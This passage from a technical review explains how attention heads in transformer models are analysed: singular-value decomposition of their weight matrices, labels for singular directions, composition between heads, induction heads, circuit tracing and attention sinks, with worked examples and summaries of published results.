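| Whole heads removed, chosen by an earlier method | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions labelled as background removed | 82.7 | 70.6 |

The labels identify the right directions far better than chance. But removing whole heads gave 20.1 of the 22.7 points gained in the worst group, so most of the benefit seems to come from finding the right heads.

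Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task and weakening the rest improved classification by 1.0 points for flowers, 0.8 for textures and 0.3 for aircraft. Gentile and colleagues also tried to suppress unsafe content. They measured how often the top ten results for an unsafe query included the matching safe item. This rate rose only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. A model trained for the purpose reached 46.3% and 62.3%, respectively.

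### Labels from the text that activates a direction

Cho and colleagues label each singular direction by the text in which it is most active. They labelled directions for all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B and for a random fifth of the heads in Llama 3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The tests that cover all ten language models in their study instead measure how much information a word carries by itself and how much it absorbs from its context.

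For each head, they took the three strongest singular directions on each side of the query-key and value-output matrices. They ran five million tokens through the model and recorded each direction's dot product with the residual stream. An automated system then described each direction from the 16 passages with the highest values. They scored each description by how well it predicted which passages activate the direction, using 8 that do and 20 that do not. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted passages that do activate the direction with the share of activating passages that were predicted, and is 1 for perfect prediction.

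One head in layer 11 has a value read direction described as references to Christmas (F1 0.93) and another described as pumpkin spice and Halloween (0.96). A head in layer 2 has one for phrases about start dates and durations (1.00). Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the F1 of random prediction, which seems too low a baseline because answering "yes" for all 28 passages would score 0.44. These chosen examples score well above 0.44, but many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that those directions may have abstract functions that a description of the text can't capture.

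Labelling directions separately can reveal several functions in one head. For example, the head with the holiday directions also has query-key directions for places. *Beyond Components* (2025) finds independent computations along different singular directions of a single head, including on the task with names. If this is common, a name like "successor head" may leave out much of what a head does.

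Cho and colleagues also tested a direction's effect on the layer-11 head by setting the corresponding singular value of the query-key matrix to zero. The head then attended less strongly from "pumpkin" to an earlier holiday word. This supports the label for where the head attends, but not the labels for what it moves, because the test changed only the query-key matrix.

Cho and colleagues' evidence on the value side is a correlation. They measured how much each of 800 words changes a model's answers to 150 questions. For each head, they added up the sizes of the word's components along the three strongest read directions, weighted by the singular values. Words that changed the answers more, such as the names of famous people, tended to have higher totals. This suggests that heads write more from informative words. However, vector length might also explain the correlation, because a longer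 vector has larger components along most directions, and they do not report this correlation for random directions.

### Why singular directions might match features

A feature is a direction that the model uses to represent something, such as whether a noun is plural. The first read direction of the SVD is the unit vector that W_OV lengthens most, the second is the one it lengthens most among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. This definition doesn't refer to features, so any match between read directions and features needs an explanation.

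Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer one for the query-key matrix, Ω = W_Qᵀ W_K. In their toy model, each token's vector is a sum of features. The model learns the feature vectors and one attention head. It must be able to reconstruct its input from the feature vectors, and the head must attend more strongly when one particular feature is present in the query token and another in the key token.

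With 20 features in 10 dimensions and a single pair to detect, the trained Ω had only one large singular value, and its two singular directions matched the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs, every pair matched its own singular directions. During training, the features that the head used also became perpendicular to the others, which reduces reconstruction errors and lets several features match singular directions at once.

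Their main theorem covers a single pair, with feature x₁ in the query and y₁ in the key. Let C_X be the sum of x xᵀ over all features that can occur in the query, and C_Y the same for the key. Training then has a unique best solution,

Ω* = α (C_X⁻¹ x₁)(C_Y⁻¹ y₁)ᵀ

where α is a constant. This matrix has rank 1. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, C_X and C_Y are multiples of the identity, and the singular directions are exactly x₁ and y₁. Otherwise the inverse matrices tilt them away from the features.

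Franco and colleagues generate the target attention from the rank-1 matrix above, as a linear stand-in for the rule "attend if both features are present", and prove that the head recovers that matrix. The theorem shows that training finds the target, but it assumes that the target's singular directions match the features, because they constructed the target that way.

A second theorem allows the features to be slightly uneven. For N features in D dimensions, write C_X as (N/D)(I + E_X), and let e be the largest singular value of E_X. If e is the same for the keys, the sine of the angle between a feature and its singular direction is less than

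τ / (1 − τ), where τ = 4e² + 4e

This bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires e to be less than about 0.11. Franco and colleagues measured values of e between 10 and 55 for GPT-2, using directions from sparse autoencoders in place of the model's features. The guarantee therefore does not apply to a model like GPT-2.

Alignment could still occur where the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Franco and colleagues froze the toy model's features and stretched them along one random direction until e reached 50. The average cosine between a feature and its closest singular direction stayed above 0.75. The chance baseline is already high, though, since a random vector in 10 dimensions has an average cosine of about 0.61 with the closest of 10 perpendicular directions. The features the head used were also perpendicular before the stretching, which favours alignment.

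Franco and colleagues' evidence from real models is stronger. If singular directions match features, a few of them should account for most of a head's preference for the token it attends to. In Pythia-160M, on the task with names, one to four directions were typically enough. When they rotated the singular directions at random and kept the singular values, this concentration disappeared, so it depends on the particular directions and not just on the low rank or uneven spectrum of Ω.

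### Stored pairs that the decomposition misses

None of these results concern W_OV, and it is easy to construct a value-output matrix whose singular directions do not match what it stores. Suppose a head reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and also reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0, 1). Adding the two outer products gives the matrix on the left:

```
Sum of outer products    Corrected for interference

     | 1    0   |              | 1  -0.75 |
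     | 0.6  0.8 |              | 0   1.25 |
```

The write directions are the eigenvectors of W_OV W_OVᵀ, which has rows (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, and the singular values of W_OV are their square roots.

| | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Read direction | (2, 1)/√5 | (1, −2)/√5 |
| Write direction | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |

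Neither stored pair appears in the table. If (1, 0) raises the logit of "Tuesday" and (0, 1) raises the logit of "Paris", the first channel raises both logits equally, while the second raises one and lowers the other. A vocabulary label for the first channel would then list two unrelated words. The channels describe the head's output correctly, but they don't show which pairs it stores.

The matrix on the right maps each input to exactly its own output and still has the same singular directions, so interference between the pairs is not the cause. Only the order of the directions changes. The channel that writes (1, −1)/√2 comes first, with a singular value of 1.58, and the other has a singular value of 0.79.

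A smaller overlap between the inputs would not help either, because the matrix with rows (1, c) and (c, 1) has the eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 for any nonzero dot product c, even 0.01. Different strengths would help. If the head in the original example stored the first pair three times as strongly, the first write direction would be only about 12 degrees from (1, 0). The SVD recovers stored pairs exactly if their inputs are perpendicular, their outputs are perpendicular and their strengths all differ.

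All three conditions were easy to meet in Franco and colleagues' toy model, because its features could become perpendicular during training and each pair had a different target. A real head has less freedom, because it shares the residual stream with many others. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have 9,216 write directions in a space of 768 dimensions. The outputs stored by one head may also be related words, such as the days of the week, whose unembedding vectors overlap. Some methods avoid the problem by splitting weights into rank-1 pieces that need not be perpendicular.

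A head may also store more pairs than it has channels. In the toy model, Franco and colleagues gave a head of width 5 as many as 10 pairs to detect. The most important pairs kept their own singular directions, while the least important ones shared the weakest directions. By the capacity estimate in the previous section, a value-output matrix in GPT-2 small could store thousands of pairs in its 64 channels, in which case most pairs would have to share channels.

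### Signs, ties and unused directions

Even when a singular direction matches a feature, its sign is arbitrary, because (−u_k)(−v_k)ᵀ equals u_k v_kᵀ. The head writes along u_k when a source has a positive component along v_k, and in the opposite direction when the component is negative, so Cho and colleagues labelled both ends of each direction. Gentile and colleagues labelled only one end, because their sums cannot contain negative amounts of a concept. Setting a singular value to zero removes both ends, including the unlabelled one.

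Another problem is that when two singular values are nearly equal, a small change to the matrix can greatly change the write directions. The matrix with rows (1, 0.01) and (0.01, 1) has singular values 1.01 and 0.99, and its write directions are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The matrix with rows (1.01, 0) and (0, 0.99) has the same singular values, but its write directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each entry differs by only 0.01 between the two matrices, yet the directions are 45 degrees apart. The plane that contains both directions is much more stable, so it is safer to interpret directions with similar singular values as a group.

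If a head copied everything in a subspace with equal strength, all its nonzero singular values would be equal. Any set of perpendicular directions in that subspace would then be a valid SVD, so the SVD wouldn't single out particular directions as meaningful. That may be one reason Campregher and colleagues found so little meaning in L15H17, the head that most strongly promotes the false word from the prompt.

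The singular value also doesn't measure how often the model uses a channel. A channel with σ = 10 writes only 0.1 if its sources typically have a component of 0.01 along v_k, while a channel with σ = 0.5 and a typical component of 2 writes 1. Ranking channels by σ_k times the typical size of v_k · x would put them in the right order, but measuring that size requires running the model on text.

Weak directions can therefore matter. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues found that the largest contributions to attention often came from the smallest singular values. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the spectra of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with those expected from random matrices. The spectra differ from random at both the largest and smallest singular values, where the singular directions overlap considerably with the main directions of variation in the activations.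 This evidence is indirect for W_OV because the paper analyses individual weight matrices rather than value-output products. Still, labelling only the three strongest directions, as Cho and colleagues did, may miss channels that a head uses.

Davis Brown reports that, in work on image models, the strongest direction was systematically less interpretable than the others. In VGG-16, a model without attention, it tended to represent a fur or hair texture common to many classes.

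### Comparisons with random directions

A plausible label is weak evidence that a direction is special, because earlier work found that automated interpretation also produces plausible descriptions for random features. Cho and colleagues warn against relying on their own F1 scores for this reason. They argue instead that singular directions matter because of their role in the weights. But every direction in a head's write subspace has some role in its weights, and the counterexample shows that the singular directions need not be the meaningful ones.

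Gentile and colleagues compared their edits with random ones on Waterbirds, but the random edits also removed singular directions. The result therefore shows that the labels help to choose which directions to remove, but not whether singular directions are better units than other directions in the same subspace. The random rotations that Franco and colleagues used for Ω would test this for W_OV. One could replace each head's 64 write directions with a randomly rotated set from the same subspace, label those, and remove the components of the write along the ones labelled as background. If worst-group accuracy rose just as much, the meaning would belong to the subspace as a whole rather than to the singular directions.

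## How later heads read what earlier heads wrote

A head's write affects the model's output only if a later component reads it. The vocabulary labels in the previous section show how the unembedding responds to a write direction, but every attention head in a later layer also reads the stream. Two heads compose when the later one uses what the earlier one wrote to compute its queries, keys or values. In the table, superscripts 1 and 2 mark the earlier and later heads, and W_QK stands for W_Qᵀ W_K.

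| Kind of composition | Virtual weights | Full product | What the earlier head affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | W_Q² W_O¹ | (W_QK²)ᵀ W_OV¹ | The later head's attention, through the attending position |
| Key | W_K² W_O¹ | W_QK² W_OV¹ | The later head's attention, through the source positions |
| Value | W_V² W_O¹ | W_OV² W_OV¹ | What the later head moves |

Elhage and colleagues call products like those in the second column virtual weights. The stream is a sum, so when the later head multiplies it by W_K², one term of the result is W_K² W_O¹ r¹, where r¹ is the earlier head's mixed value vector. The matrix W_K² W_O¹ connects the two heads directly, however many layers lie between them. In GPT-2 small this matrix is only 64 × 64, but its entries depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside each head. Comparing heads by the full products in the third column is safer because those products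 don't depend on these coordinates.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared earlier in the text, are the standard example of composition. If the text contains "A B" and the current token is A again, an induction head raises the logit of B. One attention layer cannot do this, because the key at B would contain nothing about the token before it. Two layers can:

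1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from B to A and writes information about A into the stream at B.
2. The induction head's key matrix reads that write, so the key at B describes A. This is key composition.
3. At the second A, the query describes the current token. It matches the key at B, so the head attends to B.
4. The head's OV circuit copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit of B.

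A stream with four coordinates is enough to build this. Let A be (1, 0, 0, 0), B be (0, 1, 0, 0) and a start token be all zeros. The previous-token head copies the previous token's first two coordinates into the current token's last two. In the second layer, the induction head computes its keys from the last two coordinates and its queries and values from the first two. Suppose W_Q is large enough that a match scores 5.

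| Token | Stream after the first layer | Part the key reads | Score from the last A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| A | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0) | 5 |
| A | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

After the softmax, B receives 98% of the attention. The head reads (0, 1) from B and writes it into the first two coordinates at the last A, so the model predicts B.

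Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help. The heads still attended to the token that came next in the earlier copy. The account also predicts that two matrices have mostly positive eigenvalues. The expanded OV circuit should have them because the head copies, and W_Eᵀ W_QK² W_OV¹ W_E should have them because the query must match a key made from the same token. Both predictions held for all the induction heads in their two-layer model. They had chosen these heads partly for their large key composition, but the test was not circular, because a large matrix product need not have positive eigenvalues.

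### Virtual heads

Value composition differs from the other two kinds because its result is again a kind of attention head. If head 1 moves information from position j to position k, and head 2 moves it on from k to i, together they act like one head with

- attention pattern A² A¹, whose entry for i and j is Σ_k A²_ik A¹_kj
- value-output matrix W_OV² W_OV¹.

When a later head's values read what an earlier head wrote, the two heads together act like a single head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. For example, two previous-token heads make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Query and key composition do not reduce to a single head, because their effect passes through the softmax.

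A model has far more virtual heads than real ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. These pairs cannot specialise independently, because each real head has the same attention pattern and value-output matrix in every pair.

To measure how much virtual heads contribute, Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model several times with its attention patterns frozen. In the first run they saved every head's output but did not add it to the stream, so only the direct path from embedding to logits remained. In the second run they added the saved outputs instead of newly computed ones. Each saved output came from the embedding alone, so this run included every path through one head and none through two. A third run added the paths through two heads, and the loss fell only slightly further. Because the patterns were frozen, the test measures only value composition.

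Another small model relies on different kinds of composition. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* trains a model with two layers and one head per layer on a symbolic version of that task. Subtracting the first head's output from the second head's query input cut accuracy by about 100%, compared with 93% for the value input and 27% for the key input. Since a 100% drop is worse than choosing randomly between the two names, the subtraction seems to push the second head toward wrong answers, and the percentages may overstate how much information each input carries from the first head.

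### A score for composition

The composition score measures how strongly one matrix reads what another writes:

‖W² W¹‖ / (‖W²‖ ‖W¹‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, W¹ is the earlier head's W_OV, and W² is the later head's W_QKᵀ, W_QK or W_OV, depending on the kind of composition. In the four-coordinate example, the key-composition score is √2 / (√2 · √2), or about 0.71. The query- and value-composition scores are 0 because the induction head's queries and values do not read the coordinates that the previous-token head writes to.

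Two unrelated heads do not score 0, since random directions are rarely exactly perpendicular. Let W² have read directions a_i with singular values s_i, and let W¹ have write directions b_j with singular values t_j. Then

‖W² W¹‖² = Σ_ij s_i² t_j² (a_i · b_j)²

As in the estimates of storage capacity, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically around 1/√d_model. Replacing every (a_i · b_j)² by its average, 1/d_model, gives ‖W²‖² ‖W¹‖² / d_model, so the score of two unrelated matrices is about

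1/√d_model

which is 0.036 for GPT-2 small. The ranks and singular values cancel out of this estimate, although they affect how far individual pairs stray from it. Elhage and colleagues instead measured the average for random matrices of the same shapes and subtracted it.

The score is also at most s₁ / ‖W²‖, because no write direction can produce more than s₁, the largest singular value of W². For a later head with 64 equal singular values, this maximum is 1/8, or 0.125, so the range between an unrelated pair and a perfect match is only 0.036 to 0.125.

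### The corrected diagram

Elhage and colleagues first published a diagram of these scores for their two-layer model. In it, the only notable composition was key composition with a single first-layer head, the previous-token head. They later found that the diagram was wrong because of a bug in their own library for multiplying low-rank matrices quickly.

The library used a shortcut. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other can make the result much smaller and cheaper to compute. This is valid for eigenvalues, because AB and BA have the same nonzero ones, but it is not valid for the Frobenius norm:

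```
A = | 0  1 |    B = | 1  0 |    AB = | 0  0 |    BA = | 0  1 |
    | 0  0 |        | 0  0 |         | 0  0 |         | 0  0 |
```

All the eigenvalues of AB and BA are 0, but the norm of AB is 0 and that of BA is 1.

For key composition, the library should have computed the norm of W_Q²ᵀ W_K² W_O¹ W_V¹. Instead, it moved W_V¹ to the front, giving W_V¹ W_Q²ᵀ W_K² W_O¹. This product still contains W_K² W_O¹, the overlap the score is meant to detect, but it also contains W_V¹ W_Q²ᵀ, which compares what the earlier head reads with what the later head's queries read. An induction head needs both overlaps, because its query for A must match a key that the previous-token head built from A. The faulty score therefore highlighted induction heads and hid most other composition.

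The faulty score can miss key composition, as a variant of the four-coordinate example shows. Suppose a second-layer head reads the last two coordinates with both its queries and its keys, so it attends to positions that follow the same token as the current one. Its correct key-composition score is still 0.71, but the faulty score is 0 because W_V¹ and W_Q² read different coordinates.

In the corrected diagram, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere, mainly because two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already seen induction heads in other models that match more than one preceding token. The error affected only this diagram, so it doesn't change the finding that virtual heads matter little in this model.

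### Narrow channels that the score misses

Even a correct score can miss a connection that uses only one or two directions. The SVD of the earlier head splits its W_OV into rank-1 channels, and each channel has its own score with the later head. The squared score of the whole matrix is the average of the channels' squared scores, weighted by their squared singular values. Suppose both heads have 64 equal singular values, one channel matches the later head perfectly with a score of 0.125, and the other 63 each score 0.036. The score of the whole matrix is √((0.125² + 63/768)/64), or 0.039. The perfect one-dimensional connection raises the score by only 8% from 0.036, and by less if the channel's singular value is below average.

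Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, met this problem in GPT-2 small, starting from connections that Wang and colleagues had found on the task with names. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called inhibition heads, use query composition: they write a signal at the last position that makes the name mover L9H9 attend less to the repeated name. The inhibition heads read, through their values, what a duplicate-token head (L3H0) wrote after attending from the repeated name to its first occurrence. Although these heads are known to interact, their whole-matrix scores were not reliably higher than those of random heads.

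Scoring the channels separately revealed the connections. One channel of the inhibition head L8H6 had a composition score with L9H9 that was 5 standard deviations above the average for that head's channels. The other inhibition heads also had a single dominant channel, and L3H0 had two. Merullo and colleagues found no such outlier for key composition between a previous-token head and an induction head, probably because an induction head must match thousands of tokens, which takes many directions, whereas inhibition only has to indicate which of two names to avoid. Scoring single directions can therefore miss connections that are spread across many directions.

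To test whether the channels matter, Merullo and colleagues set one singular value of W_OV to zero at a time and measured L9H9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. This difference averages about 0.7 in the intact model. Removing the channel with the highest composition score typically lowered it by 7% to 14%, except in L7H3, where it had little effect. In a second test, they kept only one channel in each inhibition head. The difference was about 0.3 when they kept the channels with the highest composition scores, but only 0.04 when they kept those with the largest singular values. A channel's singular value is therefore a poor predictor of whether a particular later head reads it.

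The signal indicates whether to avoid the first or second name, rather than the name itself. When Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its channel's write direction, L9H9 avoided the first name for multiples of one sign and the second name for multiples of the other, whichever names the prompt used. Exchanging the components along these directions between pairs of nearly identical prompts removed 97.5% of the difference between the two names' logits and changed the answer to the other name in 35% of cases. A direction optimised for this purpose achieved 111.5% and 45.1%, so the directions from the weights come fairly close to it.

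### From two names to a list

If one dimension can represent which of two names to avoid, longer lists should need more. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts that name 3 to 20 objects and then repeat all but one, which the model must supply. Moving along a single inhibition channel could direct L9H9 only to the first or last object. With three channels, each position in the list had its own region of the three-dimensional space, but the regions became small and fragmented at around 9 or 10 objects. GPT-2 small's accuracy also falls as lists get longer.

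Setting the three channels to the region for the correct position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with 3 objects. With 8 objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieves with 4. These gains show that the channels can control which object the model picks. But poor use of the channels may not cause all the errors, because the intervention also supplies the correct position, which the model would otherwise have to work out.

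In Pythia-160M, Merullo and colleagues again found an inhibition head with one dominant channel. They also searched GPT-2 small for unknown connections to L9H9, and a channel of L8H3 had the highest composition score. L8H3 attends to words that might continue the text. After "I am reading the", it gives about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that fits the verb and about 5% to one that doesn't. However, adding a large multiple of the channel's write direction raised L9H9's attention to the same word only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect was inconsistent. A high composition score shows that the later head can read a direction, but it doesn't show that the earlier head often writes there or that the model's answer depends on it.

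### Tracing a circuit from attention scores

Composition scores use only the weights, so they are the same for every text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, add the activations. With the SVD of W_QK, a head's attention score (before the division by √d_head) is a sum of up to d_head terms:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

In GPT-2 small, a few large positive terms usually account for nearly the whole score, even when the singular values are not concentrated. Franco and Crovella treat as noise the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. For example, if the terms are 9, 5, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the last four sum to −1 and count as noise. The other two sum to 14, close to the full score of 13. In practice, 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remain, and often only 2 or 3.

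The number of terms a head uses depends on its function. L4H11, a previous-token head, mostly uses one, while the inhibition head L8H6 consistently uses about six. L3H0, which has to detect that two tokens are identical, uses many. This is further evidence that matching tokens takes a wide channel.

Franco and Crovella use the remaining terms to look for the causes of the attention. They project the output of every earlier head at position i onto the relevant u_k, and its output at position j onto the relevant v_k. They keep the smallest set of heads that supplies 70% of the total contribution, then repeat the procedure from each head in that set. They trace only heads that give more than half their attention to a single token, and they exclude attention to the first token of the text, where heads usually attend by default.

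The trace started from the three name movers and covered 256 prompts. Most earlier heads seemed to contribute to L9H9 before terms were selected, but selecting them made L8H6 and two other known inhibition heads stand out. When only the most frequent connections were kept, 52% of the traced heads belonged to the circuit of Wang and colleagues, and the trace recovered 69% of that circuit.

To check individual connections, they subtracted the traced signal from the stream or added it a second time. In almost every connection tested, subtracting it lowered the correct name's advantage over the other name, and adding it raised the advantage. As a control, they did the same with other singular directions of the same head, which had less effect. The edits were tiny. When an edit changed only the later head's input, the cosine similarity between the stream before and after was usually above 0.999.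 The traced signals therefore affect the answer, but the heads outside the known circuit could be noise or real contributors that Wang and colleagues missed.

### Smaller circuits for single prompts

Later versions of the method suggest that much of what it first found was noise. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) replaced the selection rule with a counterfactual. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. To keep the problem linear, they replaced the softmax with "relative attention", which compares a token's score with the average of the others.

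*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) removed both simplifications. Its method, ACC++, treats each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate and calculates each candidate's effect on the true attention weight. It then removes the candidates with the largest effects one by one until the attention falls below a threshold. ACC++ also works with rotary position embeddings, because it rotates the token vectors first and can then use one W_QK for all positions. *Talking Heads* could not compute query and key composition scores for such models.

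The circuits for the task with names became much smaller:

| Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Most of the remaining connections use a single singular direction. The smaller circuits still account for each head's attention without the omitted components, by the method's own criterion. That criterion measures where heads attend, not the model's final answer. In separate tests, removing some of the selected signals often affected task performance too.

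Franco and colleagues then labelled the signals automatically from text, much as Cho and colleagues labelled singular directions. They count a signal as interpretable if its label fits the passages where the signal is strongest significantly more often than random passages, as rated by a judge model. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. They describe the test as a way to tell signal from noise, so a signal can pass even if its label is incomplete.

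Tracing each prompt separately revealed differences that averaging would hide. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first, while in Pythia-160M they grouped by the wording of the template. The two GPT-2 groups share many signals, but the summed signals that L9H9 receives at the same token are nearly opposite, with a negative cosine similarity. Four heads mark the correct name with a feature described as "second item in a parallel pair" when it comes second, but when it comes first, the descriptions refer more generally to parallel or repeated structure. The change of sign in L9H9's signals fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that opposite ends of one channel suppress the first and the second name.

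In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts also grouped first by name order and then by language. The same heads appeared in each language but often received different signals. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.88 for two measures of linguistic distance, but four languages give only six pairs.

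ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so a path ends when it reaches an MLP. Because all these tracing methods explain attention scores, they follow query and key composition but not value composition. They would include the connection from the duplicate-token head L3H0 to the inhibition heads only if L3H0's write also affected where those heads attend. The SVD of the later head's W_OV would allow a similar decomposition for values. Applying it to what one earlier component wrote at the source, instead of to the whole source vector, gives that component's share of the later head's write in each channel, apart from the factors for the attention weight and layer normalisation.

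## Measuring what a head writes on a given input

The tracing methods above mostly explain where heads attend. Researchers use several measures to find what a head adds to the residual stream on a particular text, each covering more of the path from the source token to the prediction than the last.

### Attention weights and written lengths

The attention weight A_ij shows how strongly a head attends from position i to position j, but not how much it moves between them. Multiplying A_ij by ‖W_V x_j‖, the length of the value vector, gives the size of source j's contribution to the head's mixed value r_i. Multiplying it instead by ‖W_OV x_j‖, the length of what the head would write if it attended only to j, gives the size of what source j adds to the residual stream.

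Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token of a text and 0.1 to another token. The first token's value-output vector has length 0.1, and the other's has length 5. After weighting by attention, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the head's output, and the other contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is over five times as long.

The longer of two value vectors can produce the shorter write. Suppose the value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 5), and the columns of W_O are perpendicular with length 1, so each write is as long as its value. If we rescale W_V to make the first coordinate of every value 100 times larger and the second 10 times smaller, and change W_O to compensate, the head's writes stay the same, with lengths 0.1 and 5. But the value vectors now have lengths 10 and 0.5.

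| | First token | Other token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attention × written length | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Attention × value length, original matrices | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Attention × value length, rescaled matrices | 9 | 0.05 |

This is again the freedom to re-express W_V and W_O, and of the two measures, only the written length doesn't depend on it.

The written length comes from *Attention is Not Only a Weight* by Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020). This is a different Kobayashi from the one who studied weight decay. Ferrando and colleagues credit the version that includes W_O to a 2021 follow-up, but the 2020 formula already includes W_O. The 2020 experiments used BERT, whose input format puts a separator token after each passage. BERT's heads give these separators a lot of attention, although earlier work had found that changing those attention weights hardly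 affects the model's predictions.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's heads write very little from separators. Across heads and texts, the rank correlation between attention weight and written length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. BERT also writes less from common words. A word's frequency rank, where 1 is the most common, had a correlation of 0.75 with written length and only 0.06 with attention. Within a head, written lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, so attention weights are a fair guide to how much a head writes from most tokens, though a poor one for a few special tokens.

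Lengths don't capture direction, so two sources can each contribute a vector of length 0.5 and still add nothing to the stream if the vectors point in opposite directions. The 2020 formula also includes the bias b on the value vectors, so it attributes W_O b even to a source with W_V x_j = 0. The head writes this bias term wherever it attends.

### Attention sinks

Most large language models have heads like the one in the example, which give most of their attention to the first token. Such a token is called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that average attention to the first token exceeds 0.8 in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

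The sink acts as the default token that Elhage and colleagues described for heads with nothing to match. A first-layer head in Gemma 7B shows how this works. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, a marker that opens every text. Barbero and colleagues found that the start token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. By default, then, the head adds almost nothing. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which studies diffusion language models, derives this from the triangle inequality. Applied to written vectors, it gives

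‖h(x)_i‖ ≤ Σ_j A_ij ‖W_OV x_j‖

so a head that puts nearly all its attention on a source with a tiny write must itself write little.

Short value vectors for the sink are common across models. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the length of the sink's value vector with the typical length in the same head, in five models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The median ratio of sink length to typical length was between 0.05 and 0.30. These ratios are for value vectors, so the ratios for what the heads write could be larger or smaller.

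For a head to treat the first position this way, the model must first recognise it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace this to the rule that each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. The first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector, while every later position gets an average. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine c with some common direction, but are otherwise random. The expected squared length of the average is then

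c² + (1 − c²) Σ_j A_ij²

At the first position, the sum and the length are both 1. With c = 0.5 and equal attention to four tokens, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, so the length is about 0.66. In Llama 3.1 8B without its start token, the length of the first attention layer's output fell from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at position 64.

The MLPs in the first two layers turn this difference into a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text. Later layers normalise the vector before reading it, which removes the length, so their heads receive almost the same input at the first position for every text. Training can set W_K to give that direction a high score and W_V to map it close to zero. A large value at the first position would add the same vector at every position that attends heavily to the sink.

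*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a few neurons produce the long vector, and that long runs of one repeated word also trigger them. That fits this account, because averaging identical value vectors gives a vector of the same length. The long vector may not be the whole mechanism. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), GPT-2 models without layer normalisation no longer had unusually long vectors at the first position, but their heads may still have attended somewhat more to that position than to others.

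Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, found that the long vector in Llama 2 lies almost entirely in the 5% of directions that the unembedding reads most weakly. Removing the directions that both the embedding and the unembedding use least often made the model's text repetitive, as expected if heads that can't use the sink copy too much from other tokens. The characteristic damage to the loss came from the first position, since it disappeared when Cancedda exchanged the weakly read components between texts at every position except the first.

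Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, where repeated averaging over many layers makes the vectors at different positions too similar. In models of about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token texts and became common with longer texts. In Gemma 7B, changing one word altered the vectors at other positions much more when the start token was missing. The Gemma result may partly reflect unfamiliar input, because they found that removing the start token from a small model always trained with it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

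Peng and colleagues' comparison of two models is evidence on the other side:

| Start token | Llama 3.1 8B: heads with a sink | Llama 3.1 8B: loss | Mistral 7B: heads with a sink | Mistral 7B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 93.7% | 2.66 | 87.5% | 2.44 |
| Removed | 89.4% | 2.79 | 1.9% | 2.39 |

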